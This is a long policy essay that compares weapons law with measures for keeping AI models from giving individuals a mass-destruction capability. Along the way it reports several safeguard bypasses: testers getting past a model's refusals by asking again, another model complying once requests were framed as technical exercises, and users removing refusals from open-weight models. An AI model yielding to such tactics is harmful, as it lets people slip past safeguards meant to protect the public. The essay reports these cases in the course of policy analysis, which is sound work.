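Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote the majority opinion in Heller, did not think the right covered every weapon. According to the summary in SCOTUSblog's *District of Columbia v. Heller*, the right protects weapons "in common use at the time", a limit supported by the old tradition of forbidding people to carry "dangerous and unusual weapons". Scalia thought it would be startling to read the amendment as protecting machine guns. The New York Times reported that President Bush welcomed the ruling, although his administration had worried about how the case might affect the federal machine-gun ban.

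The limit fits awkwardly with the amendment's opening words, which are about a militia. Scalia conceded that small arms might be useless against modern bombers and tanks, but said this could not change the meaning of the right. Some gun owners value their weapons as a check on tyranny, the closest parallel in firearms law to Zuckerberg's argument about a balance of power. Under Heller, they have a right to a pistol but not to the weapons most useful against an army.

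Justice Stephen Breyer pointed out in dissent that the "common use" test is partly circular, because what people commonly own depends on what the law has let them buy. If Congress had not restricted machine guns, they might have become common and therefore protected. In a 2016 case about a stun gun, the Court added that a weapon doesn't lose protection just because it is a modern invention. Since 2022 governments have also had to show that their gun laws fit the country's historical tradition of regulation.

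In September 2026 a federal appeals court applied these rules to Joseph Berger, a decorated Navy veteran who had more than 60 guns in his Pennsylvania house, including thirteen machine guns. Bibas (2026), in *United States of America v. Joseph Paul Berger*, upheld his conviction on the grounds that people don't commonly use machine guns for lawful purposes. Automatic fire is inaccurate, and a police chief told Congress in the 1930s that an officer firing a machine gun on a crowded street might kill ten innocent people for every criminal. Gangsters liked the early Thompson gun, but the police and the public did not. At least 29 states banned possession of machine guns between 1925 and 1934.

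Bibas also upheld the rule that Berger had to register his silencers, though one of the other two judges on the panel didn't join that part. Bibas reasoned that submitting fingerprints and passing a background check is only a small burden on a buyer, provided that officials can't refuse him at their discretion. So even people with a constitutional right to a weapon may have to identify themselves before they get it.

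Some judges have doubts about the machine-gun ban. In an opinion by Judge Willett (2026), the federal appeals court that covers Texas rejected a challenge to the ban from Jamaion Wilson, who had shot someone dead with a pistol modified to fire automatically. Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit Signals Interest in Challenge to Machine-Gun Ban* (2026) reports that the full court refused to rehear the case by ten votes to seven, but that two of the ten, enough to form a majority with the seven, were willing to consider a similar challenge in future.

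The Supreme Court is now considering a less destructive class of weapon, AR-15-style and similar semi-automatic rifles, which fire one shot for each pull of the trigger. In June it agreed to decide whether the Constitution guarantees a right to own them (*Viramontes v. Cook County, IL*, 2026). After the hearing on 2 December, CBS News' *Supreme Court appears closely split over constitutionality of AR-15 bans* (2026) called the justices closely divided. Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Is Closely Divided on AR-15 Bans*, thought them generally sceptical of the bans, but wrote that Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Amy Coney Barrett seemed unwilling to embrace the challengers' arguments.

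Gooding (2026), in *Amy Coney Barrett confronts gun rights lawyer on 'social problem' of AR-15s*, describes a recurring difficulty in deciding which weapons the Constitution protects. A test based on popularity would leave states little power over a popular weapon that turns out to be very dangerous, but under a test based on danger, the reasons for banning AR-15s seem to apply to semi-automatic handguns too, as Barrett told the lawyer defending the bans. Justice Elena Kagan found it "inconceivable" that no state could ban a technology for its "super dangerous qualities". She asked D. John Sauer, the government's lawyer, who was arguing for the gun owners' side, about people who want hand grenade launchers. Sauer replied that a weapon had to be in common use for lawful purposes to be protected.

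His answer would exclude grenade launchers, but popularity is a poor test for a technology that spreads faster than anyone can study it. More than a billion people use AI, nearly all of them lawfully. That is a strong reason to let them keep using it, but it has no bearing on whether the models should answer pathogen questions that hardly any of them ask.

### Laws that reach private people

Several federal statutes cover the last row of the table. A 1989 law makes it a crime to develop or possess a biological agent or toxin for use as a weapon. After the anthrax letters, Congress made it a crime to possess an agent or toxin of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies. The Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* (2014) explains that the equivalent law on chemical weapons forbids people to possess or use toxic chemicals except for peaceful purposes.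 In 2004 Congress set a minimum sentence of 25 years for unauthorised possession of a nuclear weapon, a device built to scatter radiation, or the smallpox virus.

The laws on biological and chemical weapons carry out treaties. Treaties normally bind governments rather than individuals, so Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 requires each member state to prohibit and prevent the banned activities anywhere under its control. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is more specific. Each member must pass criminal laws forbidding people and companies on its territory to do anything the treaty forbids to the state itself, and must apply those laws to its own citizens abroad.

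Some governments never joined these treaties, and the main nuclear treaty has no comparable article about private people. The UN Security Council filled much of this gap with Resolution 1540 in April 2004, a few months after the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan confessed to running a network that sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The resolution requires every state to pass and enforce laws against any "non-State actor" making, acquiring, possessing or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also track related materials and control their export. The resolution doesn't mention radiological weapons. The committee that oversees it can ask states for reports but can't punish them for doing nothing.

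The ban on private possession is therefore about as close to universal as international law gets. The law gives less support to the idea that states are safer owners. The biological and chemical treaties forbid those weapons to governments as well, and the United States finished destroying its declared chemical stockpile in 2023. Only nuclear law openly accepts ownership by some states but not by any individual. Even there, the five recognised nuclear powers have promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

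### Banning a purpose

Both treaties had to cover substances that have peaceful uses as well as military ones, and regulating AI raises a similar problem. Chlorine was a weapon in the First World War, and water companies use it to make drinking water safe. Botulinum toxin is among the deadliest substances known, and doctors inject it to treat muscle spasms and wrinkles. A list of banned substances would have had to leave these off or take them away from the people who need them. It would also have gone out of date whenever a chemist discovered a new dangerous substance.

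So the treaties use a purpose test, known in treaty language as the general purpose criterion. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, states may not hold biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly counts any toxic chemical as a weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and has a type and amount that fit that purpose. A hospital can justify a small stock of botulinum toxin under this test, but someone with no patients and no laboratory would struggle to justify the same stock.

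The test covers agents that nobody has invented yet, and it leaves almost all of biology and chemistry open. Its weakness is that officials can't see a purpose. The Soviet government could say its institutes were doing vaccine research, and Koblentz couldn't tell from Anthropic's cases whether the scientists involved were working on weapons. The purpose of someone working alone is even harder to detect, and it can change after they have acquired the skill.

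For this reason governments add a second kind of rule for the most dangerous materials. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows people to make nerve agents such as sarin only for research, medicine or protection, in small quantities and under government supervision. An American scientist who keeps anthrax in an unregistered laboratory breaks the law even if he only wants to develop a better vaccine.

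The purpose test forbids less than a rule against giving individuals a mass-destruction capability would. A virologist with the skill, equipment and money to start an epidemic has most of the capability, but she commits no crime unless she acquires or uses an agent for the wrong purpose. Anyone who thinks that deterrence fails against small actors should expect little from the threat of punishment. The licensing rules are a better precedent for withholding, since they keep an ingredient of the capability from nearly everyone, whatever their intentions. But they cover a few dozen pathogens and a short list of chemicals, and no government requires a licence to study microbiology.

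### Carol Bond's doorknob

A ban on certain purposes can also apply to people its drafters did not have in mind. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband was the father of her best friend's child. She repeatedly spread toxic chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and front doorknob. The friend suffered one minor burn, which she treated with water. *Chemical Weapons before the US Supreme Court* (Rietiker, 2014) calls the case a "lurid domestic dispute". Federal prosecutors charged Bond with possessing and using a chemical weapon, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison.

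The prosecutors had a good case under the wording of the statute, because the chemicals were toxic and hurting a rival is not a peaceful purpose. But in 2014 all nine justices sided with Bond (SCOTUSblog's *Bond v. United States*). In *Bond v. United States*, Roberts began with John Singer Sargent's painting of soldiers blinded by mustard gas, and argued that nobody who speaks ordinary English would put Bond's crime in the same category. He warned that the government's reading would extend the law to the detergent under the kitchen sink. He concluded that Congress had not meant to take over the states' job of punishing common assaults.

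Three justices agreed with the result but thought the statute plainly covered what Bond had done. According to the ABA Journal's *Romantic-rival injury attempt isn't covered by federal chemical-weapons law, SCOTUS says*, Scalia accused the majority of reasoning backwards, calling a clear law ambiguous because they disliked its consequences. He was probably right about the text. But he would have ruled for Bond by limiting Congress's power to carry out treaties, which would have made it harder to keep real chemical weapons from individuals. *Bond v. United States and Congress's Role in Implementing Treaties* (Dodge, 2014) notes that the majority left that power alone.

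Individuals could still be convicted under the laws on these weapons after the ruling. In 2015 another federal court upheld the conviction of an Ohio man who had kept homemade ricin in a freezer. Roberts's reading in effect adds a test of seriousness to the test of purpose, and Congress could have written the seriousness test into the statute. Anyone drafting a law against AI help with dangerous biology could learn from this, because a ban on helping with anything harmful would cover weedkiller and bleach, and judges would have to guess how much of that the legislature had meant to include.

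### What justifies a line

These laws show where governments have drawn a line, but anyone who wants to extend it to a new technology needs to know why it belongs there. The most obvious reason is the scale of the harm, and a rough calculation shows how much that explains.

The United States has recently had about 15,000 gun homicides a year, or about one for every 5,300 adult gun owners. Suppose that people who owned a more powerful weapon attacked at the same rate as gun owners commit public mass shootings, of which there are roughly six a year. Each owner would then impose more expected deaths on other people than a gun owner does if the average attack killed more than

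15,000 ÷ 6 = 2,500 people.

If each attack killed 2.5 million people, Righetti's estimate for an engineered epidemic, each owner would impose a thousand times the risk that a gun owner does. Someone can therefore consistently support a right to own handguns and oppose private ownership of engineered pathogens. The figures overstate the risk from lawful gun owners, since many murderers have their guns illegally. Still, a weapon that killed a few hundred people at a time would be hard to distinguish from handguns by risk per owner alone, because handguns kill so many people one or two at a time.

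Murray Rothbard, an American economist who wanted to abolish the state and opposed gun control, distinguished firearms from nuclear weapons on different grounds. In his essay *War, Peace, and the State* (1963), he argued that people may use violence only against those who are themselves attacking someone's person or property. A person can aim a rifle or a bow and arrow at a criminal, but a nuclear weapon is bound to kill innocent people as well, which Rothbard called "a crucial difference in kind". He concluded that nobody could ever be justified in using such weapons or threatening to. He applied this to governments too, and wanted them to disarm.

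The police chief made much the same point about machine guns, and it applies even better to a contagious disease, which spreads to people the attacker has never heard of. Rothbard's test also explains why a weapon can be unacceptable even in the hands of a good person, but the test can't be the whole explanation. *AI and Cheap Weapons* describes hypothetical swarms of small drones that could find and kill chosen people. Somebody could in principle aim such a swarm only at murderers, so it would pass Rothbard's test, but few people would want their neighbours to have one that could kill ten thousand.

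Self-defence, which is central to the American right to bear arms, supports the same conclusion as Rothbard's argument. A homeowner can stop a burglar with a pistol but not with anthrax, which might take days to kill the burglar and might also kill the homeowner. A private weapon of mass destruction might be useful for defence only as a deterrent, since a man with a nuclear bomb in his cellar would be difficult to arrest. The bomb would protect him from a tyrant, but it would also protect him from lawful punishment if a court convicted him of murder.

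These arguments are mainly about using weapons, and a peaceful collector could reply that he doesn't intend to use his. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick, a Harvard philosopher who defended a minimal state, asked how small a chance of harm must be before a person may impose it on others without their consent. We can't forbid every risk, since driving to work puts strangers in some danger. We also can't allow every risk on condition that the person pays for the damage, because he might be unable to pay, and people would live in fear in the meantime. Nozick doubted that we could use theories of natural rights to decide which risks to allow.

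If there is a limit to what individuals may own, a mass-destruction capability is a good candidate for prohibition. The collector can't compensate the dead, and his neighbours can't check that he will always stay calm and sane and keep the weapon secure. Nozick also considered the view that nobody should forbid an act that is harmless unless someone later decides to do wrong. He noticed that this view would protect a person who published the plans of a bank's alarm system. He thought the strongest candidates for prohibition were acts whose only purpose was to make wrongdoing easier. Publishing alarm plans comes close to that, but releasing a general-purpose AI model does not.

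He also thought that people who forbid a risky activity for their own safety owe something to those the ban disadvantages. His example was an epileptic who is forbidden to drive and so needs money for taxis. By the same reasoning, if a company's safeguards stop a vaccine researcher from using a model, the company or the government ought to give her another way to do her work.

Strong defenders of gun rights usually accept that some weapons are off limits. Scalia excluded machine guns, Sauer would not defend grenade launchers unless they were in common use, and Rothbard, the most radical of the three, rejected nuclear weapons altogether. As some gun-rights advocates point out, private Americans owned cannon and even warships when the Second Amendment was new, but a warship needed a crew and a harbour, and one person could not have destroyed a city with it.

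### Where the comparison weakens

Weapons law is a good comparison for the capability itself, because every justification for limiting which weapons individuals may have depends on what they could do to other people, however they got the ability. A person who could kill thousands with an AI model's help is as dangerous as one who could do it with a textbook and a gifted accomplice.

The comparison works less well for the technology around the capability. *The Case For Open Source*, a commentary in favour of freely available AI, points out that the same nitroglycerine can be an explosive or a heart medicine, and that banning civilian electronics, medicines or cars because armies use them would be disastrous. This is a good argument against banning AI models but a poor one against removing a dangerous part of them, because governments already separate the two uses of nitroglycerine by letting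 pharmacies supply the heart tablets but not dynamite.

Dangerous capabilities may be harder to separate from useful ones in AI than in guns. *AI and Cheap Weapons* argues that the skills that make a model valuable often carry over to weapons, so a developer could create a dangerous capability while trying to build a tool for medical research. Gun designers don't have this problem, because a machine gun's firepower is the reason to own one. Removing too much knowledge of biology from a model could make it less useful to doctors.

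Restricting AI could also mean giving up larger benefits than restricting guns. Gun owners value protection and sport, and people disagree about how much protection a gun gives. The possible benefits of AI include cures for diseases that kill millions of people a year. A restriction that slightly slowed all AI research could therefore lead to more deaths than it prevented, which is unlikely for a restriction on grenades. A restriction on only a narrow part of virology could be worthwhile even if it prevented far fewer deaths.

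Copying weakens the comparison in the other direction. Lee (2025), in *Should We Treat Open-Source AI Like Digital Firearms?*, observes that governments can track guns, license them and take them back, but nobody can retract an AI model once its developer has released it. This point is sound, although the post was poorly received on the Effective Altruism Forum and its talk of "programmable weapons" exaggerates what the models of the time could do. Releasing a dangerous open-weight model permanently arms everyone who wants a copy, whereas selling a rifle to the wrong person arms only that person, and the police may recover the rifle. If a model really has a mass-destruction capability, releasing it calls for more caution beforehand than selling any gun.

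### When the dangerous thing is information

An AI model is also partly information, and American law protects information from government control more strongly than it protects guns. Since 1999 it has been a federal crime to teach somebody how to make a weapon of mass destruction, but only if the teacher intends the information to be used for a violent crime or knows that the student plans to use it for one. This law applies the purpose test to speech, so it would rarely cover an AI company, which has millions of customers and doesn't know what most of them intend. In three older disputes, the government tried to stop information from spreading, whatever the purpose of the people sharing it.

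In 1979 The Progressive, a left-wing magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had compiled it from unclassified sources and interviews, partly to show that official secrecy was pointless. The government sued under a law that treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it is created. Judge Robert Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner. He weighed a delay in publication against the chance of nuclear annihilation and ordered the magazine not to print the article. Six months later a local newspaper published a letter containing much of the same material. The government dropped the case, and The Progressive ran the article that November.

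No one is known to have built a bomb using Morland's article, so people who favour openness can fairly say that Warren's fears have not come true. But good instructions are of little use to an individual or small group that can't get the materials for a nuclear bomb, and they might matter much more in biology.

The government had a weaker case against encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. In the early 1990s American law classed strong encryption software as a munition, and exporting it without a licence was a crime. Phil Zimmermann, a programmer and peace activist, wrote an encryption program called PGP. Friends put it on the internet in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years, then dropped the investigation. Meanwhile, MIT Press had printed the whole program as a book, which people could legally post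 overseas and scan back into a computer. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish his own encryption code, and federal judges agreed that computer code could be protected speech. The government relaxed most of the controls in January 2000.

Those controls did lasting damage. American companies had built deliberately weak encryption into their products so they could sell them abroad, and much of it was still there years later. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the old weak version. This episode is the best precedent for people who fear that restrictions on AI will make everyone less safe. However, the government was worried about spying and crime, not about one person killing thousands. Buterin would want encryption to spread, because it mainly protects its users and the harm from misuse is limited.

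The dispute over 3D-printed guns began in May 2013, when Defense Distributed, a Texas company run by a law student named Cody Wilson, posted files for printing a plastic pistol. People downloaded them more than 100,000 times in two days before the State Department told the company to take them down as an unlicensed arms export. The company sued, and in 2018 the Trump administration settled by agreeing to let it publish the files. Several states then went to court, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the deal. By then, anyone could find the files on other websites.

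Printed guns have killed far fewer people than factory-made ones. In 2019 a man attacked a synagogue in Halle, Germany, with homemade weapons, some of which had printed parts. He could not get through the door, and his guns kept jamming, but he killed two people nearby. Printing a gun is more trouble than buying one in Texas, and the printed gun is usually worse. That may change, and the low death toll from printed guns is no reason to expect few deaths from a technology that could give people a weapon they couldn't buy anywhere.

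In all three disputes the government lost control of the information, and in two of them it acted only after thousands of people could have copied it. These precedents suggest that a government would struggle to recall an open-weight model. They are less relevant to a model that stays on its developer's servers, because the developer can refuse one question without suppressing a publication, much as a chemist can decline to teach a stranger about nerve agents. The First Amendment's protection of free speech restricts governments and leaves private companies free to refuse. It would become an obstacle if Congress ordered every developer to withhold the same answers, or made it a crime to publish a model's parameters. Judges would then have to decide how far the protection they gave Bernstein's code extends to a file of billions of numbers that no human can read.

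## What withholding the capability would require

Governments have rarely managed to take dangerous information back once the public had it. To keep individuals from getting a mass-destruction capability, or at least from using it, governments would have to stop people developing the technology, watch everyone who might misuse it, have developers remove the dangerous part, or let only vetted people use that part. The broader measures would prevent more misuse if they worked, but they would also have greater drawbacks.

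### Giving up the technology

Joy's remedy, relinquishment, would protect people from insiders, accidents and governments as well as from small actors, because nobody would have the technology. Bostrom thinks relinquishment is hopeless as a general policy. He counts ideas and ways of organising people as technology, so a complete halt would mean ending almost all inventive activity everywhere. He doubts that anyone could do this, and says a complete halt would be an existential catastrophe because permanent stagnation would prevent humanity from reaching most of its potential.

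Giving up a single line of research sacrifices much less. Bostrom's example is laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium that might need less energy and a smaller plant. He doesn't think slightly cheaper nuclear power would make up for bombs being easier to build. More generally, he recommends "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the protection arrives first. This works only if people can tell the two apart in advance. They can with laser enrichment, but the same advance in AI may help both a vaccine designer and a poisoner.

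Scientists often say that if they don't make a discovery, somebody else will. Bostrom replies that if their work had no effect on when the discovery came, it would be a waste of money and they should stop anyway. If the work brings a dangerous discovery forward by a month, stopping gives an extra month to prepare.

Voluntary restraint tends to fail because one person who disagrees can undo it. Bostrom calls this the "unilateralist's curse", and it doesn't require any bad people. Suppose that 100 laboratories know of a dangerous method, and each has a 5 per cent chance of deciding that publication would do more good than harm. The chance that at least one publishes is

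1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4 per cent.

Some scientists tried to hold back research on bird flu, and Bostrom thinks the resulting public argument may have drawn more attention to the results than quiet publication would have. He adds that successful secrecy might leave no public record, so the known cases probably make secrecy look less effective than it is.

### Watching everyone

Preventive policing would let people keep the technology but catch anyone preparing to misuse it. Bostrom describes an extreme version, the "High-tech Panopticon", named after a prison design in which a guard can see into every cell. Everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones around the neck, which Bostrom gives the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". AI software checks the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send the police.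 Encryption offers no protection, because the cameras can see what people type.

He calculates that governments could monitor the whole world for less than 1 per cent of its GDP if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, which is an assumption about future prices. For 8.3 billion people, that is about $1.2 trillion a year, though governments would recover some of it by spending less on ordinary policing.

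False alarms could be a bigger problem. If one person in a million is planning an attack, there are 8,300 plotters worldwide. A system that wrongly accused one person in a thousand each year would accuse 8.3 million innocent people, or 1,000 for every plotter. Bostrom suggests that after several cities had been destroyed, the public might support locking up a hundred innocent people for each real plotter. Meeting that ratio would require a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 and would still imprison 830,000 innocent people.

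For a weapon like "moderately easy bio-doom", the system would also have to cover every country. Bostrom compares a state that refused to take part, perhaps because it valued privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates. So preventive policing would need a world authority strong enough to overrule such a state. Governments would also have to build the system before they knew they needed it, because building it would take years and they might have only days of warning. Bostrom considers leaving it on standby, but admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism".

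He also warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, help an intolerant majority enforce its opinions, and make everyone else guarded and conventional. A world government captured by a bad ideology, he adds, might never permit the experiments that would show people a better way. As a partial safeguard, he suggests requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone could use the system. He does not say whether the benefits would outweigh the dangers.

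Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, replied in a 2018 blog post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He accepted that Bostrom had found a new argument for stronger government, but said scholars should look equally hard for new arguments against it. He also doubted that small groups were becoming more dangerous, because nobody had shown him a data series with such a trend. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly's claim that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 2,000 years ago. He also quoted Anders Sandberg, co-author of the risk-chain model, who had found no strong trend in the damage small actors do. Sandberg noted that the heaviest weapons need large support teams, and that nuclear weapons and AK-47 rifles have about the same theoretical lethality per dollar.

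Binder's later figures support Hanson, since non-state attacks with these materials have become less common. But we can't use a record of past damage to foresee the danger from a capability that nobody has had yet. In the easy-nukes story, for example, recorded damage would not have risen until someone blew up the first city.

Hanson also objects that "bad cases make bad law". It is hard to weigh an unlikely catastrophe that more government might prevent against an equally speculative one that government might cause. This is a strong argument against a worldwide panopticon, whose harms are fairly predictable and whose main benefit depends on an invention that may never be made, but a weak one against tracking laboratory equipment or checking DNA suppliers' customers, which Bostrom recommends as first steps.

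### Removing the dangerous part

An AI developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, or leave dangerous material out of the training data. Refusals are the easiest to add and often the easiest to get around. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). The model occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. Filters such as Anthropic's classifiers are harder to evade, but they also block some legitimate scientists.

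Leaving material out of the training data is meant to prevent the model from learning the skill at all. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it announced in October 2026. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company noticed that the model was getting better at hacking during training, although nobody had set out to teach it that skill. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general training data and to security exercises at a later stage. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

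Moonshot then tested whether the model could write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in real software. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Share of hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |

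The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed but removed only about a sixth of its improvement over K3, so the released model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor. Moonshot's stated principle is only that an open release should not go beyond what public models can already do, and the company says the strongest closed models were still ahead. It also argues that open models help defenders check old code that nobody else reviews.

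Hacking may be unusually hard to remove because it is so close to ordinary programming. Specialist virology is further from what most customers want. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data of fairly small models. The models did as well as before on unrelated tasks, and they resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the missing material. But they could still use the dangerous information if someone supplied it with the question, so filtering might not be enough for a model that could search the web.

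### When anyone can download the model

Filtering the training data matters most for open-weight models, because few other safeguards survive release. AISI points out that a developer can monitor conversations, run classifiers and ban users only while it controls access. People who have the weights can also remove a model's refusals, and may even do so by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training while adapting it for harmless purposes. A licence can forbid misuse, but the developer usually cannot enforce it against someone running a private copy.

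Some developers also start with weaker safeguards. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that this Chinese open-weight model answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that testers at the non-profit SaferAI saw no refusals on offensive hacking or dual-use biology. CAISI, however, found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, though it complied with every request when the testers presented the work as a technical exercise, as a sensible attacker would.

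Özcan and colleagues want developers to release a model's weights only when there is credible evidence that the risks are manageable. But they note that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

Open weights have large benefits, however. Hospitals and companies can run the models at low cost without sending their data to anyone, and the supplier can't withdraw a model they depend on. Independent researchers can also study how the models work.

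Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought this last benefit might outweigh even a large number of deaths. He wrote *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* in 2025, after Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction. He estimated that open-weight models with this ability would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year on average than if only well-guarded closed models had it.

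Most of that figure comes from a small chance of a pandemic like Covid-19, which he counts as killing 30 million people. He thought open-weight models would raise the yearly chance of one by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of exactly 0.1 per cent would give an expected toll of 30,000, so to reach his total, the increase would have to be closer to a third of 1 per cent, or some of the pandemics would have to be much worse.

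Greenblatt called these deaths "a large tax in blood" but still thought release was probably worth it. He put the chance that AI systems would eventually take control from humans at roughly 30 per cent, and expected AI to kill perhaps 20 per cent of humanity on average. Open-weight models could reduce that danger by helping outside safety researchers and by showing the public what AI can do. He therefore advised people worried about a takeover not to campaign against release, though he didn't campaign for it either.

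A small reduction in danger would be enough. Twenty per cent of 8.3 billion people is 1.66 billion. If open-weight models killed 100,000 people a year for five years, release would break even by lowering the larger toll by one part in 3,300. But if release raised that toll by the same fraction, the harm from release would double. Greenblatt concedes that open weights also help outsiders build more powerful AI, which he thinks is probably bad, and says he hasn't fully justified his view of the balance. His conclusion depends much more on that view than on the 100,000 deaths a year.

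One reader objected that safety researchers mostly use small open models. If so, developers could withhold their largest models and lose little of the research. Greenblatt himself said the benefits would shrink if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models.

Greenblatt would also change his mind about more capable models. He thought release would probably be harmful once models could speed up AI research by about half, or could copy themselves and survive without human help. He was less sure about models that could greatly help to develop new biological weapons, but expected them to raise the danger substantially. In June 2026, Anthropic already found it hard to say whether Mythos 5 had reached the company's threshold for new kinds of weapon. An equally capable open-weight model would be close to the point where Greenblatt's case for release no longer holds.

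### Grading access by user

A company that keeps control of its model can give different people different versions. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. The organisations used it, through Project Glasswing, to find and repair flaws in their own software. On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. OpenAI also announced a less restricted version of GPT-5 for vetted life scientists when it released the model in August 2025.

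Graded access reduces the number of people who have the capability. At Righetti's rate for people outside the sciences, 8.3 billion people with the capability would make about 83 attempts a year to start an epidemic. At his much higher rate for biologists with doctorates, 10,000 of them would make only about 0.003 attempts a year. Vetted virologists also have much of the skill already, so the model adds less to the danger they pose than to the danger a novice poses.

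A vetted person can still carry out an attack, as the FBI concluded Ivins did when he had permission to work with anthrax. Vetting checks an applicant's past, so it can't predict a breakdown ten years later. A company can keep records of what vetted users ask and require a second person to approve the most dangerous work. It should apply the same rules to its own staff, who may be able to use the model without safeguards. Vetted users can also lend or sell their accounts, as the resellers in Anthropic's September report did with ordinary ones. Bostrom points out that when countries vet scientists separately, a dangerous person can look for the country with the weakest rules.

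Honest people will also lose out. A university laboratory in a rich country can prove who it is and what it does, but a self-taught biologist or a scientist in a country that American companies refuse to serve can't easily do so. Some of the researchers in Anthropic's report may have hidden their identities for that reason. Bostrom is unsympathetic to amateur genetic engineers and asks whether glow-in-the-dark house plants are worth the danger. But an epidemic may start in a country whose scientists nobody has vetted, and those scientists would need good tools before anyone else.

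Anthropic itself chose the members of Project Glasswing. A private company can do this quickly, but the people it turns away have no court to appeal to, and some of them may be its competitors.

The US government has also begun to influence who gets access. A June 2026 executive order, number 14409 according to Forkast, called for a voluntary framework under which officials could examine the strongest models up to 30 days before release. The order says it does not create a licensing requirement. But the export-control directive that cut off Anthropic's two best models came that same month, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, the national security law publication Lawfare concluded that this was a licensing system in practice, in an article titled *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing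 System*. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

Judge Bibas's condition for silencer checks is that officials can't refuse a buyer at their discretion. A secret framework backed by export controls doesn't meet that condition. Because the framework is secret, companies don't know what they have to do to pass, and the public can't tell whether officials are judging danger or rewarding friends. A published law with fixed criteria and a right of appeal would be slower, but it would make access to AI harder to use as a political weapon.

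Even a fair licensing system would not bind a developer abroad. Forkast notes that Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 a week before the White House framework was due. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Washington debated a ban on open-weight models over the summer and decided against it. Moonshot could still have published Kimi if a ban had stopped American companies from hosting or selling it.

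### How much time restriction buys

Some writers conclude that dangerous capabilities will spread whatever the leading companies do. Helen Toner, a CSET researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argued in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that the first developer to reach a capability spends heavily, but the cost then falls quickly and others follow. She calls the time before others catch up an "adaptation buffer" and wants governments to use it to build defences.

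The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more hostile to restriction. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that keeping AI in a few hands creates single points of failure and that governments should invest in resilience instead. They also doubt that changes to a model alone can make it safe, because the same persuasive email could be honest marketing or part of a fraud. This argument holds for emails but is weaker for requests for help in making a dangerous virus spread more easily, which have far fewer innocent explanations.

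How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones gives a rough idea of how long the buffer is. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between an open-weight release and the first public closed model with the same overall score. Several leading open-weight models were two to six months behind at release. Epoch AI, a research group, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. The gap is often longer on hacking. AISI measured four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) found about the same for a newer model. *How far behind are open models?* reports eight to ten months on private tests but four to six on public ones, perhaps because developers can tune models to tests they have seen.

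Anthropic's warning that Mythos 5.1 could help people make known weapons dates from 1 September 2026. If open-weight models followed at these intervals, they would reach the same level on the following dates:

| Measure | Lag | Open-weight models catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, overall score (Raschka) | 64 days | 4 November 2026 |
| Average, overall score (Epoch AI) | 4 months | January 2027 |
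| Hacking (AISI) | 4–7 months | January–April 2027 |
| Private tests (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8–10 months | May–July 2027 |

The first date has already passed. When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, the model's overall score equalled that of Claude Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1. That doesn't show that Kimi is as good at biology, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other skills from its hacking tests. Four to ten months is only a reasonable guess for biology.

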